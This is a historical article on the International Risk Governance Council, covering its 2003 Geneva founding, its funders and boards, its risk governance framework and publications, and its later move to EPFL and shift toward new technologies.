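# History of the International Risk Governance Council, from Geneva founding to EPFL center and closure

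## Why the council was founded and how it began in Geneva

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) was a Swiss non-profit foundation that brought scientists, officials and companies together to work out how to deal with risks that no single authority controls. It began in Geneva in June 2003 and moved its office to EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2012. The center that ran its work at EPFL closed on 31 July 2023, and the foundation closed afterwards. Looking back, IRGC describes its mission as improving the management of "emerging and systemic risks". An emerging risk is either new or a familiar risk under new conditions. A systemic risk can spread through connected systems and cause failures far from where it began. According to *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by eight people who led or advised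 it, the council mostly kept to dangers to health, safety, the environment and security, and left primarily economic or social risks alone.

### Why "governance" and not "management"

On its history page, IRGC traces its origins to public anxiety in the late 1990s. Several crises, faster technological change and more frequent and severe natural disasters had made people feel that policymakers were "losing control" over some risks. Officials and the public wanted factual certainty, but researchers often could not provide it and struggled to explain to decision-makers how much they did not know.

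Mad cow disease (BSE) fits the description about as well as any crisis, though IRGC does not list the ones it had in mind. British vets identified BSE in cattle in 1986, and for years ministers assured the public that beef was safe to eat. In March 1996 the government told parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in people. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British beef. By then BSE had also reached other countries, including Switzerland.

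A ministry can manage parts of a problem like this. It can order a cull or keep certain organs out of the food supply. But the outcome also depended on cattle feed makers, slaughterhouses, scientific advisers with little evidence, health officials, and foreign governments deciding whether to keep buying. Someone had to judge how much doubt to admit in public and how to weigh farmers' certain losses against an unknown number of deaths. Risk governance means the institutions, rules and processes by which many parties identify, judge and handle a risk. Risk management, in the narrower sense the founders were reacting against, is what one authority does within its own remit. According to Morgan and colleagues, the founders agreed that many risks could not simply be "managed" or "controlled".

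Wolfgang Kröger, the Swiss-based safety engineer who became the council's founding rector, later made a more technical case for the same view. In his Lausanne lecture *Risk Governance*, Kröger (2013) blamed "silo thinking", in which research and regulation remained split by discipline and sector while the systems they dealt with had become interconnected. His main example was the European electricity grid, which ran as one synchronized network from Lisbon to Bucharest. Competing companies had replaced monopolies, more power was crossing borders, and investment had lagged. On 28 September 2003, three months after the foundation began, a blackout cut off 56 million people in Italy for up to 18 hours. Kröger listed the main causes as heavy power flows from Switzerland to Italy, flashovers on the lines, and poor coordination between neighbouring grid operators, which no operator could have fixed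 alone.

Kröger gave that lecture ten years after the founding and drew heavily on the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, so it is better evidence of how his thinking developed than of what anyone argued in 2002. The council also used its vocabulary somewhat loosely. Renn and Walker's *Global Risk Governance*, a 2008 collection in IRGC's own book series, includes a statement that the council's purpose was to help the "understanding and management" of emerging global risks. But outsiders did notice the word "governance". Peter Sutherland, who headed risk and compliance at an Australian insurance group, wrote in a foreword to the collection that the language was the first striking thing about IRGC's approach, because it framed the subject more broadly than other risk frameworks did.

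### From informal talks to a foundation

The founding took roughly three years, and the early part is poorly documented. Morgan and colleagues say it began "at the beginning of the century", when a small group of leading figures from companies, governments and universities held informal discussions at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland. The group concluded that the world lacked an organization devoted to improving risk governance.

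Manning Muntzing, an American lawyer and expert in nuclear regulation, later described a more definite moment. In 2002 he accepted an invitation to speak on how to address risk globally. He said that, as a lawyer, he concentrated on structure and procedures, so he proposed an international organization to consider risk around the world. Kröger, who was chairing the meeting, agreed with the proposal and, with help from others, organized further meetings on how to proceed. Muntzing calls it only "the Swiss meeting". It may have been one of the Engelberg discussions, but neither his account nor the retrospective identifies it as such.

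Kröger was well placed to take the idea further. According to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Wolfgang Kröger*, he had held a chair at ETH Zurich, the other federal institute of technology, since 1990 and had directed research on nuclear energy and safety at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a federal research institute. The project next needed a sponsor inside the government, and it found one in Charles Kleiber, the state secretary in charge of education and research. Morgan and colleagues call Kleiber "a driving force" in making IRGC a free-standing non-profit foundation.

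On 29 November 2002 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, sent parliament a dispatch requesting funds for education, research and technology from 2004 to 2007. In a short paragraph on IRGC, the cabinet said it intended to provide 1.6 million francs in support from 2004 and expected the council to set up its seat in Geneva shortly, in premises provided by the canton. Officials were still looking into whether international companies might pay a third of the budget. The Secretary-General of the OECD backed the initiative, and the cabinet thought other countries, notably the United States, would probably contribute.

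The wording does not make clear whether the 1.6 million was a yearly amount or the total for all four years. The cabinet's overview of costs for international cooperation has no separate line for IRGC, so it is also unclear which credit would have covered the money. Whether yearly or total, the amount was small for a government that was spending about 450 million francs a year on international cooperation in research and technology. Muntzing remembered the Swiss pledge as "substantial", which seems fair for an organization that did not yet exist and had already been promised an office.

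If Muntzing has the year right, his speech, Kröger's follow-up meetings and the cabinet's decision to offer support all fell within eleven months. By then the project also had a host city and a prominent ally at the OECD. Because that is fast for any government, it seems more likely that the speech gave form to something already under discussion than that it started the process, though firmer dates for the Engelberg talks could change this.

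The founders drafted a charter in 2003 and established IRGC in Geneva as a private foundation that June.

### Who created it

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the council's origin. Muntzing's account begins with his own proposal. Morgan and colleagues credit the Engelberg group as a whole, and list Muntzing among the "key players" of the early days without mentioning a speech. According to IRGC's history page, the State Secretariat for Education and Research, Kleiber's office, "decides to establish IRGC" in 2003. In another version, the Federal Assembly, the Swiss parliament, created the council after academics from various countries proposed it to the State Secretariat.

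The claim that parliament created the council is the easiest to test, and it does not hold up well. The cabinet's request came with draft spending decrees and three draft laws, on universities, research and international cooperation in education, none of which set up a risk council. The paragraph on IRGC describes a body already on its way to Geneva, which the government proposed to support. Parliament's role was to vote on federal credits, and a private foundation in Switzerland is created by a founder's deed, not an act of parliament. The story probably grew out of the budget request, when people mistook a vote on funding the council for a vote on creating it.

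It is harder to determine how much the State Secretariat did. Morgan and colleagues write that it "assisted in creating the organization", a much weaker claim than that it decided to establish it. Documents from the time fit the weaker wording somewhat better. According to Muntzing, the experts had agreed on the idea and met about it before the Swiss government announced its support, and in 2002 the cabinet described an initiative that it would help to pay for. Still, the foundation probably would not have opened in 2003 without the office's money and Kleiber's insistence, and IRGC's own phrase may mean little more than that.

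The Muntzing and Engelberg stories can both be true. Muntzing was there, but he was describing the importance of his own speech, and later in the same talk he says only that he "helped to start" IRGC along with eight other organizations. The retrospective's eight authors do not include Muntzing, Kröger or Kleiber, and they thank Christopher Bunting, the council's first secretary general, for details of the early years. Its account of events before June 2003 therefore seems to be partly second-hand, and it appeared more than twenty years after them. The evidence best fits a collective founding, in which a circle of experts and executives already wanted such a body, a lawyer told them what form it could take, an engineer kept the meetings going, and an official found the money.

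### What Switzerland wanted from it

Morgan and colleagues explain why Switzerland suited IRGC. It is in the middle of Europe but outside the European Union, and it has long hosted international bodies such as the World Health Organization, the World Meteorological Organization and the World Trade Organization. Its reputation as an international host was useful because much of the council's work was to concern risks that cross borders. The country also had risk experts in government, industry and universities for the council to draw on.

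Switzerland's own reasons for wanting IRGC appear in the rest of the cabinet's 2002 request. Ministers argued that small countries have no choice but to widen their scientific cooperation, and 97 percent of Swiss federal spending on international research and technology was going to Europe. They wanted lasting partnerships outside Europe, and they wanted the country to be seen as open to the world and strong in science. The paragraph on IRGC comes directly after plans to strengthen Swiss science outposts in Boston and San Francisco and to consider new ones elsewhere, with Beijing as a candidate. A body in Geneva with American money and the OECD's approval would have served the same policy.

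Switzerland also had domestic worries, having argued over nuclear power and then gene technology. In 1998 its voters rejected an initiative to restrict genetic engineering. The cabinet said the public was divided between people who saw such research as dangerous tampering with nature and people who welcomed its benefits, and warned that the rift could block useful work or drive it abroad. A foundation named Science et Cité had started in 1998 to get scientists and citizens talking. Ministers presented IRGC as international cooperation rather than as part of that effort. But their description of the problem is close to IRGC's own account of the late 1990s, and Kleiber's office dealt with both subjects.

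### The charter and the first office-holders

The cabinet had described IRGC's purpose in one line: to produce the knowledge needed for handling risks in a scientifically sound and practical way. The charter of 2003 was more ambitious. As Muntzing read it out, IRGC was to help governments, companies and other bodies, and to strengthen the public's trust in how risks are governed and in the decisions that follow. It would do this in four ways:

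- by reflecting different views and practices
- by providing independent and authoritative information
- by improving how people understand and assess important risk issues, including the ambiguities in them
- by designing governance strategies that were innovative, efficient and balanced

Public confidence is the most important addition here, because IRGC's own account of its origins begins with the loss of that confidence. This aim can conflict with providing independent information, since an honest assessment of a risk can lower confidence in the people handling it. The stated aims set no priority between the two. They also include no power to make or enforce rules. IRGC could only inform and persuade, so much depended on whether officials would listen.

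José Mariano Gago was the first chair of the Foundation Board, which made the decisions. Morgan and colleagues give his post as Portugal's Minister of Science and Technology, but he had left that office when the government changed in 2002. He returned to government in 2005, and Renn and Walker's 2008 list of board members gives his post as Minister for Science, Technology and Higher Education. Kröger became founding rector while keeping his professorship in Zurich. Granger Morgan, of the department of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, chaired the Scientific and Technical Council, the group of outside experts responsible for the work program. By 2008, Kleiber and Muntzing sat on the board, and Donald Johnston had succeeded Gago as its chair. Johnston had been Secretary-General of the OECD in 2002, when the Federal Council cited that office's support.

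## How the independent foundation worked, 2003 to 2012

The secretariat, a full-time staff in Geneva, ran the organization day to day under the Foundation Board, while the Scientific and Technical Council supervised the studies. Muntzing also lists an advisory committee and external auditors.

Renn and Walker name twelve Board members and eighteen Council members in 2008, with Kröger on both bodies. Most of the Board members had run large organizations. Besides Johnston and Gago, they included a Chinese vice-minister and several company executives. The Council was mainly researchers, but it also included a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive and an executive from the insurer Allianz.

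In practice the two bodies overlapped. According to Morgan and colleagues, the Council set its first work program jointly with the Board in 2004. The Board could also refuse to put the foundation's name on a finished text, as it did in 2010. Bunting ran the secretariat, and Marie-Valentine Florin later took over. The staff also did some of the writing. Katherine Walker co-edited the 2008 book, and Caroline Kuenzi wrote its case study on nature-based tourism with a Council member.

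### Money and independence

Public money came from the State Secretariat and the Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation. Morgan and colleagues name five companies that also gave money: the reinsurer Swiss Re, the consultancy Oliver Wyman, and three power companies, Électricité de France (EDF), Germany's E.ON and the Swiss firm ATEL, now part of Alpiq. The governments of Austria, the United States, China and South Korea gave money or in-kind help.

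The retrospective's list doesn't give amounts, and the *Annual Reports* on IRGC's website start with 2013, the year after it left Geneva. It is unclear whether companies ever paid a third of the budget, the share Swiss officials had considered in 2002, or how much IRGC depended on any one of them.

Three of the five companies had an executive on the Board in 2008. They were Christian Mumenthaler, Swiss Re's chief risk officer, who was vice-chairman; Pierre Béroux, who oversaw risk at EDF; and John Drzik, the chief executive of Oliver Wyman. The Board also included Kleiber from the State Secretariat and Walter Fust, who headed the development agency, the two Swiss public funders. Kleiber and Fust stayed on the Board after leaving those posts, which suggests that seats belonged to individuals rather than simply coming with a contribution.

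Companies also helped with the studies. In its plan for a project on failures of risk governance, IRGC (2008) listed Swiss Re's emerging-risk team and Oliver Wyman's risk management center as active partners, along with a security studies center at ETH Zurich.

IRGC responded to doubts about all this by saying that it drew on experts from the public and private sectors to produce fact-based recommendations "untainted by vested interests or political considerations". In the same plan, it argued that companies had to take part because they create and handle many of the risks in question, and neither governments nor businesses could govern those risks alone. According to Muntzing, the safeguard was that experts from around the world drafted the documents and IRGC insisted on exposing the drafts to conflicting opinions. IRGC also told readers that its sources of income could be found on its website.

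These are statements of intent by the organization and one of its Board members, so they can't show how independent the work was. But some companies had a reason to want a body that the public would see as independent. In a foreword to the 2008 book, David Slavin, who headed a business innovation unit at the drug company Pfizer, complained that critics misused the precautionary principle to promise people a world without risk. He warned that nanotechnology might lose public acceptance, as nuclear power had in Britain. Slavin hoped IRGC could become the trusted third party that industry lacked, which it couldn't do if people took it for an industry mouthpiece.

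### The 2005 framework

The 2004 program had three strands. One, on the core concepts of risk governance, stayed central for as long as IRGC existed. The other two were probably nanotechnology and critical infrastructure, since IRGC published white papers on both in 2006.

Ortwin Renn, a sociologist at the University of Stuttgart and a member of the Council, led the conceptual work. A team of social and natural scientists, engineers and lawyers studied how existing institutions identified and handled risks, and where they tended to go wrong. After peer review, IRGC published the resulting framework in September 2005 as a white paper, *Risk Governance – Towards an Integrative Approach*.

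China's vice-minister for science and technology, Liu Yanhua, hosted IRGC's first Beijing conference the same year. Morgan and colleagues date it to 2003 in their text and to 2005 in a photo caption. The caption is almost certainly right, because Sutherland, the Australian insurance executive, recalled first hearing of IRGC in early 2005, before the conference, then signing up and being invited to speak.

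The framework begins with pre-assessment. Before anyone measures the risk, the parties agree on how to frame the problem, look for early warnings, decide which institution should deal with it and choose the scientific conventions to apply. Framing can determine how well a later rule works. One case study that Renn and Walker collected deals with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in soft raw-milk cheese. American authorities framed the issue as preventing illness and banned unpasteurized milk from such cheese. A minority of consumers framed it as their own choice and knowingly disregarded the law.

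The next stage, appraisal, has two parts. Scientists estimate the physical harm and its likelihood, as in any conventional risk assessment. Social scientists carry out a "concern assessment", a study of what different groups fear, expect or associate with the hazard. IRGC considered this second part one of the new features. The book's introduction uses a Japanese dam to explain why it matters. In the 1960s, planners designed a barrage on the Nagara River to secure water supplies and reduce flooding, but they did not consider the wider risks it would create. Groups worried about fish and the river's ecology went to court, and the barrage took more than 25 years to complete. A study of local concerns might have revealed these objections while the design could still change.

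The parties then judge how tolerable the risk is by considering the evidence and the concerns together. They may find it acceptable, which means it needs no further action; tolerable, which means the benefits justify the activity as long as someone reduces the risk; or intolerable, which means the activity should not go ahead. In the management phase, those responsible choose among the options for avoiding, reducing or otherwise handling the risk, carry out the decision and watch the results.

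Renn's team put communication at the center of their diagram, rather than making it a step in the sequence, because they wanted it to happen throughout. They also wanted to separate appraisal from management, so that the people who study a risk are not the ones who decide what to do about it. But both groups share the work of pre-assessment and of judging whether a risk is tolerable.

### Four labels for what people know

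Users of the framework classify a risk as simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous before choosing a response. The labels describe how much is known about the risk and how far people agree on it, not how dangerous it is, so a simple risk can kill far more people than an ambiguous one.

| Label | What makes the risk hard to judge | Main response | Who should take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Very little: the causes are clear and values are not in dispute | Routine tools such as technical standards, labels and cost-benefit analysis | The responsible agency |
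| Complex | Many causes interact | Gather the best expert evidence, and build in safety margins and backup systems | The agency and outside experts |
| Uncertain | Gaps in knowledge leave the likelihood or the harm unclear | Take precautions, contain the hazard and prepare for surprises | Also industry and other groups directly affected |
| Ambiguous | People interpret the same evidence differently or disagree about values | Seek common ground through open discussion | Also the general public |

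The European power grid, Kröger's main example, is a good case of a complex risk. Engineers understand each part well, but they also need models of the whole system and spare capacity. More expertise would help much less with genetically modified crops, where part of the dispute is about what kind of farming people want. An agency that treats such a dispute as a gap in the science can commission studies for years without getting closer to settling it.

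The labels also limit how much participation the framework requires. IRGC held that all stakeholders had something to contribute, but a public consultation on every routine hazard would exhaust everyone involved, so Renn's team called for wider participation only as a problem became harder to settle. But somebody has to assign the label first, and officials who call a risk simple are also deciding that few outsiders need to be heard. Many risks fit more than one label, and some may need a different one as evidence comes in.

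Sutherland considered the classification an important contribution and was surprised that, as far as he knew, nobody had introduced it before. Other readers were more critical of the framework. IRGC commissioned formal critiques and printed them in the 2008 book, whose introduction calls the framework "simple, but comprehensive". Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, and Marjolein van Asselt recognized its strengths but wanted IRGC to simplify it further, position it better and rethink parts of it.

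In their closing chapter, Renn and Walker conceded part of this. They accepted the need for a simpler way of evaluating risks and returned to the distinctions among complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, but did not try to answer every comment. More generally, they argued that the framework had always been a work in progress and was never meant as a manual, since specialists would still have to carry out the individual tasks. They also admitted that most of their case studies were retrospective, and that the real test would be using the framework on a risk before the outcome was known.

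The review was fairly friendly. Two of the commissioned critics, Löfstedt and Warner North, were members of the Council by 2008, and Renn was the framework's main author, co-edited the book and co-wrote the reply. But the book also had critics from outside the Council. One of them, the sociologist Eugene Rosa, questioned basic matters, including how the framework defined risk.

### Nanotechnology, from white paper to policy brief

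Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a meter, gave IRGC a chance to use the framework early. Its products were already reaching the market, but more advanced versions were still in development. The Council could also draw on Mihail Roco, senior adviser for nanotechnology at the US National Science Foundation, and on Renn, who could supply the method.

The white paper came out in 2006. Roco, Renn and Alexander Jäger also presented the work in a chapter of the 2008 book, the only case study there that also looks ahead. In the pre-assessment, they divided nanotechnology into two "frames", one for passive materials, such as particles that make a coating harder and then stay as they are, and one for active materials and systems that change while in use. They listed deficits in existing nanotechnology governance, then worked out management strategies for each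 frame and considered what role international bodies might play.

IRGC also took the proposals to an international conference. Participants commented on the two frames, the management recommendations and how to put them into practice, and some of the feedback concerned perspectives from outside rich countries. In 2007, IRGC followed the white paper with a shorter policy brief. It then narrowed the subject to food and cosmetics, and published a report in 2008 and another brief in 2009.

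The white paper alone would not have reached many decision-makers. Even Sutherland, who managed risk for a living, found the discussion well beyond his normal business experience and felt he was "travelling in unknown territory". The briefs were for people with even less time for theory.

IRGC issued more publications on nanotechnology than on any other specific topic of the Geneva period, four of the eighteen that Morgan and colleagues list. On bioenergy, it published a concept note in 2007, then a policy brief and an executive summary in 2008. For its work on pollination by insects and other animals, the list includes only a concept note from 2009.

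### Why risk governance fails

While working on nanotechnology, bioenergy, infrastructure and carbon capture, IRGC's experts kept finding the same weaknesses in very different institutions, so they decided to study the weaknesses directly. The result, *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009), describes 10 common deficits in assessing risks and 13 in managing them. A deficit is either something missing, such as basic data, or a failure to act or to act successfully.

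Morgan and colleagues date the report to 2019 in their main text and to 2009 in their table of publications. The correct year is 2009. The report has a 2009 copyright and mentions a policy brief due late that year, and IRGC (2017) also dates it to 2009.

Its treatment of mad cow disease shows how several deficits can build on one another. At first scientists knew too little to judge the danger to people, and expert groups could only call harm to human health "unlikely". Nobody was to blame for this deficit of factual knowledge. Ministers then made the problem worse by presenting the experts' doubt as an assurance of safety, even as evidence grew that the disease could infect other species, including cats and pigs. IRGC classed this as misrepresenting information about risk.

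The government also managed the risk poorly. It banned the feeding of meat and bone meal to cattle and other ruminants, but concern for the industry delayed the ban by five weeks. It also banned certain cattle organs from human food but enforced that rule laxly. The health department, which was responsible for people, and the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for animals and farming, cooperated slowly or not at all. By 2001 the disease had cost the British government an estimated £4.4 billion. By September 2009, 165 people had died of the human form.

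This is a useful diagnosis, but the project did little to test the list. All 23 deficits already appear in the 2008 plan, in nearly identical wording. The plan called for illustrations from eleven episodes, including asbestos, the collapse of Enron and the SARS outbreak in Toronto, and the final report summarizes six case studies. The experts chose these cases to illustrate deficits they had already identified, so the cases cannot show whether 23 is the right number or which deficits matter most. IRGC suggested that organizations use the report as a checklist to find their own weak spots. It also warned that nobody can assess risks well just by working through a checklist, because some failures come from an inability to imagine that anything unexpected could happen.

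### Solar radiation management and the limits of consensus

IRGC usually published its conclusions in its own name. Doing so became difficult with solar radiation management, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space. IRGC organized a workshop on the subject at the Gulbenkian Foundation in Lisbon with the Portuguese government, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Calgary. Participants came from North America, the European Union, China, Russia and India.

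*Cooling the Earth Through Solar Radiation Management*, by Granger Morgan, the Council's chair, and Katharine Ricke, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon, followed in 2010. They argued for research into cooling the planet, which they did not propose as a substitute for cutting emissions, and gave two reasons. First, a region facing failed harvests and deadly heat might start cooling the planet on its own, and other countries would need research to respond in an informed way. Second, the climate might change so fast that countries would consider acting together, and without research they would have to decide with no studies of the benefits and costs. Morgan and Ricke also proposed an "allowed zone", a set of limits within which scientists could run experiments in the atmosphere without creating significant risks.

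According to Morgan and colleagues, the Board "was not comfortable" releasing the paper as an official product because the subject was so controversial. IRGC published it as a signed opinion piece instead. It later did the same with papers on a few other disputed topics, including one in 2015 on small nuclear reactors, where it took no position on expanding nuclear power. The account of the Board's reluctance comes from the paper's lead author and seven colleagues, none of whom was on the Board in 2008. They do not say which members objected, or whether anyone disagreed with the argument or only with having the foundation's name on it.

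The compromise gave policymakers a detailed argument early in the debate without requiring ministers, officials and executives to endorse it. But readers could no longer assume that people from different countries and sectors had agreed on the conclusions, and such agreement was much of what IRGC had to offer. Under the framework, solar radiation management was both uncertain and ambiguous, so it called for discussion well beyond experts. A signed paper could help start that discussion, but it had only its authors' authority behind it.

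## The move to EPFL and the change of mission, 2012 to 2023

After nearly ten years, the State Secretariat carried out what Morgan and colleagues call an extensive review of IRGC's "added value". It then proposed that an institution in the ETH domain host and support the council. The ETH domain is the federal group of EPFL, ETH Zurich and four research institutes. Officials wanted IRGC to work more closely with Swiss research and education, and to benefit them more.

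In 2002 the cabinet had presented IRGC as international cooperation, a way to win partners outside Europe. Now IRGC's main public funder wanted Switzerland to get more of the benefit. The review probably didn't mean that officials thought the work was poor, since in that case they could have let the funding lapse. But the foundation could hardly refuse. Its chairman also knew the State Secretariat well. Kleiber, who chaired the Foundation Board from 2010 to 2012, had run that office when IRGC began.

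ETH Zurich had a good claim to be the host, because Kröger worked there and by 2013 was running its Risk Center. But Philippe Gillet, EPFL's vice-president for academic affairs, said that his university would create an International Risk Governance Center, and that offer seems to have settled the matter. Morgan and colleagues mention no other reason for choosing EPFL. IRGC already had some contact with the university. According to *IRGC 2011 annual event on risk governance*, a notice on the disaster-prevention website PreventionWeb, the council planned to hold two expert roundtables there on 3 November 2011.

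### A move in stages

The secretariat moved from Geneva to the EPFL campus in June 2012. According to IRGC's *Annual Report 2013* (2014), EPFL replaced the State Secretariat as main funder on 1 January 2013, for a budget period running to 2016. Morgan and colleagues date EPFL's funding from 2012, but IRGC wrote its annual report much closer to the event. EPFL is itself a federal institute, so much of the money probably still came indirectly from the Swiss government.

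The center that Gillet had offered took longer, and IRGC has given more than one date for it. On its home page, IRGC says that the center organized its activities from 2015. In its timeline, IRGC says that EPFL established the center in 2016, but also that the center closed in 2023 after 12 years, which would mean that it opened before the office moved. The best-supported date is 2016, which IRGC repeated in its annual reports for 2017 and 2018. IRGC's *Annual Report 2015* (2018) also still appeared under the Council's name, with EPFL as a postal address. The 2015 date may refer to EPFL staff taking over the work before the center formally existed.

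In 2013 IRGC helped EPFL set up a Center on Risk Analysis and Governance, and that November the two held a three-day symposium on uncertainty. IRGC counted this center as an academic network partner, alongside departments at Carnegie Mellon and MIT, so it was separate from the center that later took over IRGC's work.

### Two bodies with the same initials

For its first few years at EPFL, the foundation kept its Geneva structure, with a secretariat equivalent to four full-time staff. The main change was that Gillet became chairman of the Board while still a senior officer of EPFL, which paid most of the foundation's bills.

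IRGC's *Annual Report 2017* (2019) describes "two distinct and independent entities" from 2016 on: the foundation, under federal supervision, and the center, a unit of EPFL. The people who did the work were now at the center. Marie-Valentine Florin, the foundation's managing director, became the center's executive director. EPFL's staff profile, *Marie-Valentine Renée Agnès Florin*, lists her in that post, which suggests that EPFL employed her. A three-person management committee ran the center, made up of an academic director, Florin, and Gérard Escher, who had helped arrange the move for EPFL. The first academic director was Bruno Oberle, followed by James Larus, dean of EPFL's computer science school.

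The center also had its own advisory board, and from January 2018 members of both bodies met for an annual strategy meeting. By 2019 IRGC credited the foundation with a "guiding role", which probably meant advice, contacts and reputation more than day-to-day control. The foundation's website kept all publications since 2005 and, in 2017, drew almost three times as many visitors as the center's. Granger Morgan had become chairman of the foundation's Board by 2018.

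The foundation and the center were less separate in practice than IRGC's description suggests. They shared an address, and Oberle sat on the Foundation Board while he was the center's academic director. Another EPFL professor, Andreas Mortensen, was the board's vice-chairman.

The Scientific and Technical Council did not continue after the change. By 2017 IRGC was thanking the council's "previous" members, some of whom had moved to the Foundation Board. According to IRGC's *Annual Report 2014*, the council had approved IRGC's publications, so its end meant that this group of outside scientists no longer approved the staff's work before it was published. IRGC still sent its full reports and policy briefs to peer reviewers, but not its workshop reports, which it was publishing in growing numbers.

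EPFL was never IRGC's only funder. In 2013 Swiss Re, Oliver Wyman, a European research project on emerging risks and Portugal's science foundation also contributed. Swiss Re appears again in the acknowledgments for 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2019, making it the most regular outside supporter. The State Secretariat returned in a smaller role, helping to pay for workshops on precision medicine, which tailors care to a patient's genes and other data. By 2019 the European Commission was funding IRGC's part in three research projects, on infrastructure, digital governance and nanotechnology. IRGC named these supporters but never said how much each one gave.

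### How far the mission changed

IRGC's stated mission changed little. In the 2017 annual report, Gillet repeated the four methods in the 2003 charter almost word for word, but added research and education to IRGC's activities and left out the charter's aim of strengthening public trust in how risks are governed.

The omission fits with IRGC having come to see officials and researchers as its main audience, though it may not have been deliberate, and IRGC later held a workshop on trust in precision medicine. In 2013 the Board had decided to strengthen IRGC's role in policymaking. IRGC was to "translate, aggregate and synthesise" knowledge for decision-makers more than develop deep expertise of its own.

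IRGC's description of its subject changed further. In 2013 it spoke of "emerging, global systemic risks". By 2017 it had added the opportunities and risks of new technologies, and one of its tests for choosing a topic was whether poor governance was holding back a promising technology. IRGC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) described risk governance for a university like EPFL as "creating the conditions necessary for new technologies to be deployed and adopted". It added that a new application should also be economically viable, socially acceptable and respectful of the environment. Even with these conditions, the emphasis had shifted from the founders' worry that governments were losing control of risks. A body that exists partly to help technologies get adopted will find it harder to recommend against adopting one.

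The publication lists that Morgan and colleagues compiled are a better test than the mission statements because they record what IRGC did. A 2012 note on social media appears on both lists, but the table leaves it out of the later column. Deciding what counts as a new technology takes some judgment, and the count here includes nanotechnology, synthetic biology, carbon capture, climate engineering, small nuclear reactors, autonomous cars, precision medicine and everything listed under digitalization.

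| | Geneva, 2003 to 2012 | EPFL, 2012 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All publications | 27 | 44 |
| On core concepts | 9 | 16 |
| On specific issues | 18 | 28 |
| Specific issues: new technologies | 9 | 18 |
| Specific issues: digitalization | 0 | 9 |
| Specific issues: workshop reports, highlights or proceedings | 0 | 11 |

New technologies rose from half of IRGC's work on specific issues to nearly two-thirds. This was a real but limited shift, since IRGC had worked on nanotechnology from the start. The choice of technologies changed more. IRGC stopped working on pollination and bioenergy, and computing and medicine, both strong fields at EPFL, came to dominate. Larus, who joined EPFL in 2013, wrote that he was responsible for "pulling some of IRGC's focus" towards computer security and artificial intelligence.

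Core concepts still made up about a third of IRGC's publications. In *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework*, Florin and Bürkler (2017) reissued the 2005 framework in short form, still as a generic resource for each organization to adapt. Publications on core concepts also remained in demand, accounting for 73 percent of the downloads that IRGC tracked through its registration system in 2017.

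The format of the publications also changed. Eleven of the 28 later publications on specific issues are workshop reports, summaries of highlights or conference proceedings, while the Geneva list has none. Such documents were quicker and cheaper to produce than a white paper, and suited a small staff whose brief was to synthesize. They also required IRGC to take fewer positions, because a workshop report can record that experts disagreed without deciding who was right.

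IRGC continued to bring experts together, sometimes using more rigorous methods. In November 2013, it held a meeting on small nuclear reactors with Carnegie Mellon and the Paul Scherrer Institute for participants from reactor vendors, utilities, regulators and laboratories. Between presentations, participants filled in detailed workbooks with their own judgments of six designs, including the risk that each design might help spread nuclear weapons. This gave the organizers every expert's opinion, not just the views of those who spoke most.

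### Serving Swiss research and teaching

If the move was meant to benefit Swiss education, the visible results were modest. In 2013 IRGC expected training to become "a central activity". In 2017 Oberle was still writing that teaching would need more energy and that IRGC was preparing for it. Florin taught one undergraduate course on risk governance each year. In 2018 and 2019 Kenneth Oye, a political scientist from MIT who had long advised IRGC, added a master's and a doctoral course while visiting EPFL.

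In 2020 Florin began a more practical doctoral course. Students took part in an IRGC expert workshop, then had to turn the science into something policymakers could use. Three students joined the first workshop, on the risks of moving to a low-carbon economy. IRGC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) described education as a "small but growing" part of the center's activities.

IRGC probably did more for EPFL by linking its researchers with policymakers, though that role could be awkward. In spring 2020 EPFL was leading work on a protocol, later adopted by Google and Apple, for Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. That May, IRGC published an article on the trade-off between privacy and effectiveness in such apps. It favored apps that protect privacy, the approach EPFL was known for, but also described the weaknesses of digital tracing and warned against neglecting testing. The advice may well have been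 sound, but the center was assessing a kind of technology that its own university was developing, a problem the foundation had not faced in Geneva.

### Are European rules really stricter?

In 2017 IRGC published *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation*, based on a study written for the European Parliament the year before. It was some of the best work of the EPFL years, though it had little to do with EPFL's laboratories. It tested the common belief that Europe regulates risks cautiously while the United States waits for proof of harm, by comparing European and US regulatory standards in food safety, car safety, chemicals and the licensing of medicines.

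They found that European rules were not generally stricter than American ones. The two were about equally strict in some areas, and neither was consistently stricter in the rest. Morgan and colleagues describe a similar mixture in attitudes to genetic engineering. Americans accepted modified crops that worried Europeans, but they hardly differed over medical uses of the same techniques.

The finding mattered for trade talks, where each side could suspect the other of lower standards. IRGC also concluded that where rules do differ, governments can compare the results and improve their own. One government reader told IRGC that it was useful to have "nailed the myth" of a precautionary Europe and a reactionary America. The study was descriptive, though, and covered four sectors. Comparing standards also cannot establish which population is safer, because officials may not enforce the stricter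 one. A reader from a non-governmental organization noted that the report came too early to reflect the new US administration's approach.

### Guidelines for systemic risks

The *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* followed in 2018, after two expert workshops in Potsdam the previous year. They deal with complex adaptive systems, such as financial markets and ecosystems, whose parts keep adjusting to one another. These systems can absorb pressure for years, then pass a tipping point and settle into a very different state. IRGC argued that conventional risk management was not enough for them.

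The 2005 framework starts from a risk and asks who should deal with it. The 2018 guidelines start from an organization inside a changing system and set out seven linked steps. IRGC's *Annual Report 2018* summarizes them as follows:

1. Explore the system, define its boundaries and locate the organization within it.
2. Develop scenarios, including changes already under way.
3. Set goals and decide how much risk and uncertainty is tolerable.
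4. Work out strategies with others for each scenario.
5. Deal with unexpected barriers and sudden shifts.
6. Decide on the strategies, test them and put them into practice.
7. Monitor the results, learn and adapt.

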